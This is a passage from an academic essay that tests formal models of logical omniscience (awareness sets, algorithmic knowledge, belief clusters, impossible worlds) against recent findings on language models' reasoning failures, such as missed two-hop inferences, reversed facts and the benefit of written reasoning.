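The contradictory sets contained a chain of five rules, the starting fact, and a statement that one of the intermediate items was false. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as correct, but the instruction-tuned models almost never gave that answer. The researchers acknowledge that "True" is not a logical error, because contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic and the prompt did not explain how to handle a contradiction. Awareness logics have the same difficulty, because an agent that believes all the premises considers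 no world possible, and so explicitly believes both the conclusion and its negation if it is aware of them. None of these logics represents how an agent notices a contradiction.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) varied the story and the inference separately in standard puzzles from epistemic logic. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Someone announces that at least one child is muddy and then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy themselves. A child can work out the answer from what the others say. Gabay and colleagues gave the language model the role of one child, or of one gymnast waiting to hear who has reached the final.

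Most of the models tested still did well when an unfamiliar story replaced the familiar one. All of them did much worse, with either story, when each participant could see only a random selection of the others. Performance therefore fell much more with a harder inference than with new vocabulary, which is the opposite of what one would expect if missing concepts were the main obstacle. But when participants can see all the others, the puzzle has a simple formula that models may have learned from textbooks, so some of the drop may come from no longer being able to use that formula rather than from the harder inference.

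### Easy questions asked many times

The best current models rarely fail on easy questions when asked once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar questions. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each was only 86 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

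Consistency looks worse partly because it requires 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors concentrate on particular questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

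For the best 12 models, all the errors were on a single question in 61 to 85 percent of the families that contained any error. A model that lacked a concept should fail on most of the questions in a family that use it, so these models clearly had the concepts and could usually apply them.

About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture rather than from faulty inference. For example, the model miscounted objects or misjudged a direction. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph lacks information about the photograph, so in awareness logic the error lies in its accessibility relation R, regardless of what the model is aware of.

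Awareness logic fits a smaller group of errors better. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, ignoring a changed detail that was in the prompt. This can be called unawareness of a premise if awareness requires more than the premise being in the text.

### What written reasoning adds

Models that reason before answering can now solve very hard problems. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. When a model reasons in writing, it adds new sentences to the text and does more computation before it answers. Awareness logics have operators such as [+Q], which adds the atomic propositions in Q to the awareness set. These operators can represent the new sentences but not the extra computation.

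If the prompt already contains every name and relation that the reasoning uses, vocabulary-based awareness predicts no benefit from writing, because adding Q to an awareness set that already contains it changes nothing. The same holds in the partition logic, which uses the same kind of awareness set.

Kelly and colleagues' results on text questions conflict with this. With low reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 55 percent chance of answering a whole family of mathematical and symbolic questions consistently, and with high effort it had a 98 percent chance. These tasks include sorting lists and reversing strings, where the question mostly supplies the terms. On questions about pictures, the same increase in effort raised the score only from 67 to 70 percent.

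One could avoid the conflict by treating each intermediate conclusion as a new atomic proposition, as Kubono and Tojo do with the sum of 60 degrees in their geometry exam. Writing the conclusion down could then make the agent aware of it. But the model has to derive the conclusion before writing it, and the logic does not represent that derivation.

### Filler text and recalled facts

To separate the effect of new sentences from that of extra computation, researchers have replaced a model's reasoning with text that contains no information about the question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeating the sentence "Let me think." until it was as long as the original reasoning. Most of their questions were simple factual ones that need no decomposition.

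This filler raised accuracy from 21 to 26 percent on one set of questions and from 46 to 55 percent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On one set, the improvement declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. Filler of any length helped less than real reasoning.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested the content of the reasoning. They extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right.

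This is the best evidence for an awareness effect among these experiments, because the facts came from the model itself. An experimenter who names the bridge may give the model new information, but here the prompt contained facts the model could already produce, which is close to what [+Q] represents. Often, though, the facts were related to the topic but did not imply the answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare the effect to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The partition logic can describe this effect only if we assume, for each question, that the related fact separates worlds the model would otherwise confuse.

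The recalled facts could also be false, and reasoning that contained a false fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Since awareness alone cannot create a false belief, a false fact that causes an error must also have changed what the model takes to be true.

The position of the filler also matters. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested filler on tasks such as adding two recalled numbers. Fifty counting tokens between the question and the answer raised the Kimi model's accuracy from 27 to 36 percent, and fifty dots raised DeepSeek's from 21 to 24 percent. Filler before the question did not help. The prompt contains the same words in either case, so a measure of awareness based only on which sentences are in the text cannot explain the difference. Computation can explain it, because the model can't start working on a question before reading it.

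| Text added | New relevant sentences? | More computation on the question? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler before the question | No | No | None |
| Filler after the question | No | Yes | Modest improvement |
| Facts from the model's own reasoning, with reasoning off | Yes | A little | Most of the improvement from reasoning |
| Full reasoning | Yes | Yes | Largest improvement |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't show exactly how much each ingredient contributes. But filler helps in these rows even though it adds no relevant sentence, so awareness can't explain all of the benefit of written reasoning.

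### Naming the bridge or working through sub-questions

For two-hop questions, the most useful comparison would be between a prompt that only names the bridge and one that makes the model work through both steps. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) studied the second kind by giving Gemma-3-27B two documents and a question that required both. In one example, the model had to name the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer. One document gave the cast information that Shirley Temple played Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, and the other listed Temple's government posts. The documents could be in different languages.

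Both facts and the bridge between them were in the prompt, but the model did not always combine the facts. For up to 18 percent of the two-hop questions it answered wrongly, it could answer both sub-questions correctly. If awareness means presence in the text, the partition logic implies that these failures cannot happen.

The model could also answer a question correctly without being able to name the bridge. When the languages differed, it got the first sub-question wrong for up to a third of the questions it answered correctly. Removing words from the first document still changed the probability of the right answer, so the model was using that document. A model can therefore use a bridge it is unaware of, if awareness is measured by asking the model directly.

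The order of the documents also mattered. In the cases where the model had answered correctly without being able to name the bridge, it did worse when the document containing the answer came before the one containing the bridge. An awareness set has no order, so it is the same for both orders.

Telling the model to think step by step only partly reduced its failures to combine the two facts. Meng and colleagues report that a more structured, three-stage prompt raised accuracy from 10.1 to 66.5 percent. The model first answered the sub-question about the bridge, then the second sub-question with the bridge filled in, and finally the original question with both sub-questions and its answers in view.

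That improvement is less informative than it looks, because the final prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to repeat it. In a failure to combine two facts, the model has by definition answered the second sub-question correctly, and that answer also answers the original question. The experiment cannot show whether naming Shirley Temple would have been enough, because no prompt added only her name to the original question.

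Supplying the bridge did help in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, but it also gave the model information. A fairer test for Lena's case would follow the open question with one of three texts of equal length:

- filler that says nothing about Lena
- the filler with "Could Lena be Japanese?" in it
- the model's own work on where Lena is a citizen, stopping before it names a head of state

If the model lacks awareness of the bridge, the second text should help much more than the first. If it lacks computation, the first two should help about equally. The third text might help more than either, because it also establishes that Lena is Japanese, which the bare question leaves open.

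Even a complete written derivation does not guarantee the right answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model wrote out the steps to the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

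## Whether awareness sets explain the failures better than rival models

Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness can describe any pattern of answers, including a language model writing out a correct derivation and then giving a different answer. Its ability to describe that failure is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

### How awareness sets fit any list of answers

Halpern and Pucella show that, for any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, some awareness structure fits the description and contains an agent that explicitly believes exactly the sentences on the list. The list may be contradictory.

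*Proof.* Use a single world w where the description is true, let no world be accessible from it, and let 𝒜(w) = F. With no accessible world, the agent implicitly believes every sentence, so it explicitly believes exactly those in F. ∎

An experimenter could record a thousand answers from a model, put every sentence the model asserted into the awareness set, and get a perfect fit. The fit would be just as good if the answers had come from coin tosses, and it would not help predict the next answer. Halpern and Pucella also prove that these structures have no laws of belief, since their only valid formulas are those of propositional logic, with each "the agent believes φ" treated as an unanalysed letter.

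For sentences about plain facts, requiring an accessible world excludes only contradictory lists. Suppose that the sentences in F are of this kind and can all be true together. Let w be a world where they are true, make w accessible from itself, and again let 𝒜(w) = F. The agent then explicitly believes exactly F. One world is still enough to model Lena's case. The agent believes b (Lena is a citizen of Japan), h (H is Japan's head of state) and the rule, and its awareness set leaves out a (H is the head of state of Lena's country).

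Like the awareness set, the accessibility relation R in a standard possible-worlds model is arbitrary. But under every choice of R, an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so the standard model can be wrong about an agent, and it is wrong about language models. General awareness logic avoids refutation because it rules out almost no combination of beliefs.

Awareness can explain an omission only if something other than the answers determines what is in the awareness set. One option is to measure it, for example by decoding the bridge from a model's activations before looking at its answer. Another is to intervene on the prompt. If mentioning a sentence there puts it in the awareness set, the logic implies in advance which answers should change. Neither has worked very well so far, since models fail on claims that are in the text, and text without relevant content can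 help them. A third option is a rule that generates the awareness set.

### Flexibility by design and awareness computed from beliefs

Defenders of general awareness can reply that Fagin and Halpern meant it as a flexible framework, not a theory of any particular agent. Probability theory does not specify how likely rain is, and nobody considers that a defect. Halpern and Pucella describe a case that suits such a framework. Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but she doesn't know or care what algorithm Eve uses. She can include some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where Eve is not, and assign a probability to each group. This is a sensible use of awareness sets, but it takes Eve's success or failure as given. Explaining why a language model misses a consequence requires an account of how the model reaches its answers, and Alice can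 ignore the equivalent question about Eve.

Another reply removes the free choice by computing awareness from the agent's beliefs, as Lorini and Song do. They start from a belief base, a list of the sentences an agent explicitly believes. The agent is aware of an atomic proposition if the proposition occurs anywhere in the list. The agent considers a state possible if every sentence in the list is true there.

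Suppose the list contains b, h and the rule "if b and h then a". The agent is aware of a, because a occurs in the rule. It also implicitly believes a, because a is true wherever all the listed sentences are true. But a is not on the list, so the agent does not explicitly believe it. Awareness and implicit belief are no longer enough for explicit belief because, as Lorini and Song put it, the agent may not have inferred a yet.

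Unless the agent is required to be consistent, its list can even contain "not a" alongside b, h and the rule. With that list, the agent considers no state possible and implicitly believes everything, but it explicitly believes only the four sentences on the list.

This answers half of the objection, because nobody can choose the awareness set to fit a missing answer. But awareness no longer explains the omission, since the agent is aware of a and still misses it. The explanation now depends on the belief base, which can be any list of sentences and so can also fit any set of answers.

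Awareness sets lack an account of how an agent gets from one belief to another. Huang and Kwast's *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience* takes up Kurt Konolige's suggestion that awareness could work in two ways. If it works as a filter, the agent computes all the consequences of its beliefs and then discards those outside the awareness set. If it works as a "derivator", the agent does not pursue any line of thought that requires deriving a sentence outside the set.

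The difference matters if Lena's awareness set contains b, h, the rule and a, but not the joint sentence "b and h". With a filter, the agent believes a, as in Fagin and Halpern's logic. With a derivator, it has to derive "b and h" before it can apply the rule, so it never reaches a. This is the right result for the geometry student who is aware of the answer but not of a step on the way to it. The derivator also makes a new prediction, that mentioning a in a yes/no question will not help but mentioning "b and h" will. However, an agent aware of every step would still complete a derivation of any length, and language models do not.

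### Algorithms with a limit

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows a sentence if its algorithm answers "Yes" to it, rather than "No" or "?". For Lena's case, the algorithm could look for a sentence in a store of facts and, if it isn't there, try to derive it in at most n steps. Deriving a takes two steps, one to join b and h and one to apply the rule. With n = 1, the agent knows b, h and the rule but answers "?" to a. With n = 2, it also knows a. An experimenter could estimate n from questions about other people and then predict the answers about Lena.

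Halpern and Pucella give an example from computer security. Analysts of security protocols usually assume an adversary that can take intercepted messages apart and decrypt them with keys it has, but cannot break the encryption in any other way. These rules determine what the adversary knows for every possible set of messages, including unsent ones. An awareness set would need a new entry for each message.

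The two approaches are closely related. An algorithm is sound if, among other things, it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every accessible world.

*Claim.* For every sound algorithm, some awareness set gives the agent the same explicit knowledge.

*Proof.* Let the awareness set contain exactly the sentences to which the algorithm answers "Yes". By soundness, the agent implicitly knows all of them. It therefore explicitly knows exactly those sentences. ∎

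The awareness set records the algorithm's output, which the algorithm itself explains. But an algorithm can also be just a record, if it answers "Yes" to every sentence on a finite list and "?" to everything else. The algorithmic approach explains a model's failures only if there is evidence that the model runs something like the proposed algorithm.

Some evidence of this kind comes from a small transformer that Zili Zhang and colleagues trained. It behaved like an algorithm that consults a series of tables once, in a fixed order, and fails if it has to return to an earlier table. A looped version of the transformer could go through the tables twice.

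Contradictions are harder to explain, because a sound algorithm never answers "Yes" to "not a" if the agent's information makes a true. Representing a model that names the old head of state therefore requires either different information or an unsound algorithm. Reversed facts require a change to the algorithm's input. The algorithm takes a complete sentence, and "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" is the same sentence whichever name the question leaves out. To represent the two questions, the algorithm has to accept a sentence with a gap in it. If it then stores each fact under the name that came first in training, it can find the second name from the first but not the reverse.

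### Separate clusters of belief

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent, and everything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis did not believe everything. He explained that the beliefs belonged to separate fragments, which guided his behaviour in different situations. Fagin and Halpern's "society of minds" works in much the same way.

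Each fragment, or cluster, is a set of possible worlds. As Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, define it, the agent believes a sentence if the sentence is true throughout at least one cluster. Three ordinary worlds are enough for Lena's case:

| World | b | h | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | true | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false | false |
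| w₃ | false | true | false |

For the omission, let the clusters be {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₃}. The agent believes b because of the first cluster and h because of the second, but does not believe a, which is false at some world in each cluster. For the contradiction, let the clusters be {w₁, w₂} and {w₃}. The agent believes b because of the first cluster, and h and "not a" because of the second. No cluster is contradictory, so the agent does not have to believe that Paris is in Peru.

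Among the formal models, this is the best account of contradictions, and it is falsifiable. In w₃, Lena still has her old citizenship, and closure holds inside each cluster. If a language model names the head of state of her old country because the cluster containing w₃ is active, it should also name that country's capital and official language when the questions refer to "Lena's country" in the same way. Mixed answers would require more clusters, and each added cluster weakens the explanation.

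Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, apply the idea to degrees of belief. They say that a credence function q respects an entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). Suppose that q respects every obvious step in a proof from A₁ to Aₙ. Then

$$q(A_1) \leq q(A_2) \leq \dots \leq q(A_n),$$

so q also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however hard it is to see. No single set of credences can get every easy step right and the whole proof wrong. Elga and Rayo therefore give the agent several credence functions, one for each kind of situation in which it has to choose, and list them in an "access table".

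Their main example is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Someone may know how to spell "dreamt" and still leave the squares blank, although they would answer "yes" if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. They can access the information only when the word is salient. This closely resembles the difficulty language models have with reversed facts, which they also handle better when the missing name is among the options.

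An access table with a separate row for every prompt would fit any answers, and so would an awareness set. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that a table could become a "laundry-list" of dispositions, and require the rows to be general enough to describe the agent systematically.

Closure inside a cluster causes a different problem. Bjerring and Tang point out that if one cluster contains the premises of a proof and the necessary rules of inference, the agent must also believe the conclusion. Two premises and a few rules can be enough to prove extremely complicated theorems. A defender of clusters could say that the premises and rules are never in the same cluster, but if minds can be that fragmented, an agent may believe "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" and still draw no conclusion about fountains. The theory then no longer predicts anything about the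 agent's reasoning. The models that failed on long Prolog proofs had every premise and rule in one prompt, so the defender would have to assign parts of a single prompt to different clusters.

Schwarz (2026) objects in *Logical omniscience* that existing models of fragmentation do not explain why people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. One formal answer is to take premises p₁ to pₙ and give the agent one cluster for every group of k premises, containing all the worlds where those k premises are true. The agent then believes whatever follows from k premises or fewer and misses anything that needs more.

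This also suggests why writing could help. A written conclusion is a single sentence even if it came from several premises, so the agent can combine it with the next premise. But the construction does not answer Bjerring and Tang, because a proof from only two premises can still be long.

### Worlds where logic fails

Huang and Kwast report that Hintikka saw only one reasonable solution to logical omniscience, which was to admit worlds that seem possible to the agent but are logically impossible. Veikko Rantala developed a semantics for such worlds. In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world has a list of the sentences true there, and the list need not obey any logic.

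Suppose an agent considers two worlds possible. One is an ordinary world where b, h and a are true, and the other is an impossible world whose list of true sentences contains b, h and the rule but not a. The agent believes b, h and the rule because they are true in both worlds, but it doesn't believe a, which is true only in the first. To believe "not a" as well, it would have to consider only impossible worlds possible, and then its beliefs could be any list of sentences.

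It is not clear which impossible worlds to include. Hintikka suggested Rantala's urn models, in which the stock of individuals can change between one quantifier and the next. They might describe someone who gets lost in nested quantifiers, but the inference about Lena has only one quantifier. Schwarz doubts that such worlds describe the failure at all. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows how the opponent's bishop moves but has failed to use that knowledge. The player does not seem to be imagining a situation where the bishop can't move, or where its move is harmless.

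Halpern and Pucella have a partial answer. An agent usually describes its possible worlds roughly rather than listing them one by one, and the description may include worlds that closer inspection would exclude. Someone who does not know whether a large number n is prime considers a world where it is and a world where it isn't, although one of these is impossible. A simple test can remove obviously impossible worlds, and more resources allow it to remove more.

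In Lena's case, there are eight worlds, one for each combination of truth values for b, h and a. Learning b and h leaves two, one where a is true and one where it is false. A weak test keeps both. A stronger test checks them against the rule and removes the world where a is false, so the agent then knows a. Written reasoning could correspond to a stronger test, and long derivations could correspond to inconsistencies that a weak test misses. I find this more convincing than choosing impossible worlds by hand, but the explanation now depends on the test, which is an algorithm.

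### Ignorance about words

Stalnaker keeps ordinary possible worlds and argues that people who seem not to know a necessary truth often don't know what a sentence means. Schwarz gives the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but they don't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

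In Lena's case, the claim is that the model does not know that "H is the head of state of Lena's country" expresses a truth. But the sentence's truth follows from other facts about words that the model seems to know. Suppose an agent knows that "it rains" and "if it rains, the match is off" both express truths, and that whenever "A" and "if A then B" express truths, so does "B". In every possible world where all this holds, "the match is off" expresses a truth too. Knowledge about sentences is therefore also closed under entailment, and Bjerring and Tang explain that Stalnaker introduced fragmentation partly for this reason.

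Unfamiliar words may explain some cases in which a small model's success depends on how a question is phrased. They do not explain why models fail to reverse facts learned in training, since the same models can reverse such facts when they appear in the prompt.

Schwarz argues that it also fails for much human reasoning, using the example of explaining to a ten-year-old why an integer is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits x and y is 10x + y, which equals 9x + (x + y), and 9x is always divisible by 3. The child already knew each of these things, including what the words meant, and the explanation only helped her put them together.

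### Information in an unusable format

Schwarz concludes that logical omniscience is mainly a problem about retrieving information. An agent stores information in many formats and has to convert it into the right format for a particular action. This can go wrong because the conversion is too hard or the relevant information is badly indexed, and failing to combine two facts is only one kind of failure.

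Much of the evidence about language models fits this description. Reversed facts look like an indexing problem. In Shi's edited models, the representation of "Lena's country" was often not in a form that later layers could use, and LEGIBLE raised accuracy by changing that representation. If the later layers use the old country instead, the result is a contradiction.

The weakness of Schwarz's view is that "could not retrieve it in the right format" can describe almost any wrong answer. Schwarz wants a theory that is more realistic than standard Bayesianism without depending on the details of an agent's cognitive architecture, but is unsure whether one exists. Depending on those details is less of an obstacle for language models, because researchers can inspect the architecture.

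*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes the idea more precise. A system has access to some information, for a given behaviour in a given condition, if it is disposed to make the behaviour depend on that information. Replacing the bridge inside a model comes close to testing this, because it shows whether the answer changes when the bridge does.

The paper also describes a simple machine that receives two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second within a time limit, using a rule of inference. It may derive s₂ from s₁ and s₃ from s₂, but run out of time before deriving s₃ from s₁. It fails in this way even though it has neither separate clusters of belief nor coherent credences. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) outlines a more general logical framework that models the resources an agent uses for each inference as it carries out a task with a chosen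 strategy. Such accounts are close to algorithmic knowledge, but they put more emphasis on how the system stores and transforms its representations.

### Where the formal models differ

A good fit to a list of beliefs cannot show which formal model is right, because Halpern and Pucella's theorem covers algorithms, impossible worlds and plain lists of what an agent knows as well as awareness sets. The models differ once the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world. This requirement rules out contradictory beliefs in the models that use awareness sets or impossible worlds, although those two still differ on beliefs about beliefs. It does not restrict algorithms or plain lists, because they determine knowledge without using worlds.

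Suppose only v is accessible from w and from v, and φ is true at v. Let 𝒜(w) contain only "I believe φ", and let 𝒜(v) contain only φ. At w, the agent explicitly believes that it believes φ, but it does not believe φ, because φ is not in 𝒜(w). In a model with impossible worlds, an agent cannot be wrong in this way if at least one of the worlds it considers possible is logically possible. The difference disappears if the actual world has to be among the worlds the agent considers possible.

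Adding probabilities creates a larger difference, which matters more for language models. With awareness sets, Halpern and Pucella assign probabilities to ordinary worlds, so the usual laws of probability hold, and a is at least as probable as "b and h". If impossible worlds also have probabilities, a can be less probable than "b and h". Suppose an ordinary world where b, h and a are all true has probability 0.4, and an impossible world whose list contains b, h and "b and h" but not a has probability 0.6. Then "b and h" has probability 1, but a has probability 0.4.

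Impossible worlds can therefore represent a model whose credence is above 0.75 in both b and h but below 0.5 in a. No awareness structure can do this if its probabilities are meant to be the model's own credences. Treating the probabilities as objective avoids the conflict, but the structure then doesn't represent the model's degrees of belief.

### The models compared

In the table below, "fits" means a model can be set up to match a finding after the finding is known. "Predicts" means the finding follows from an assumption that can be checked independently. The entries for awareness logics assume that at least one world is accessible and that information stays the same between prompts.

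| Model | Omission | Contradiction | Reversed facts | Failure on longer derivations | Improvement from written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General awareness | Fits | Rules out | Fits if the two wordings are different sentences | Fits | Fits |
| Vocabulary-based awareness | Rules out unless awareness varies with the prompt | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out if the prompt supplies all the terms | Rules out if the prompt supplies all the terms |
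| Partition logic | Predicts if a premise goes unnoticed | Rules out | Rules out | Fits if the model overlooks premises | Predicts only if the model notices new facts |
| Belief base | Fits | Fits | Fits if the two wordings are different sentences | Fits | Fits if written conclusions join the list |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Predicts from a step limit | Fits only if the algorithm is unsound | Predicts from a one-way index, with questions that contain a gap | Predicts from a step limit | Predicts if written steps become new input |
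| Clusters of belief | Fits | Predicts if a cluster still contains the old fact | Fits if access depends on the question | Fits if each cluster holds few premises | Fits if writing makes more facts accessible |
| Impossible worlds | Fits | Fits only if all the worlds considered are impossible | Fits if the two wordings are different sentences | Fits with a weak test for impossibility | Fits with a stronger test |
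| Ignorance about words | Fits only with clusters | Fits only with clusters | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Retrieval in a usable format | Predicts from where the model stores each fact | Predicts if later layers read the old fact | Predicts from a one-way index | Fits if long searches fail more often | Fits if writing converts the information |

Algorithms and retrieval explain most of these findings better than awareness sets do, while clusters give the clearest formal account of contradictions. A researcher could also combine the models by using one cluster for each kind of question and a step limit inside each cluster. That would cover every column, but the researcher would have to measure both the clusters and the limit independently of the answers.
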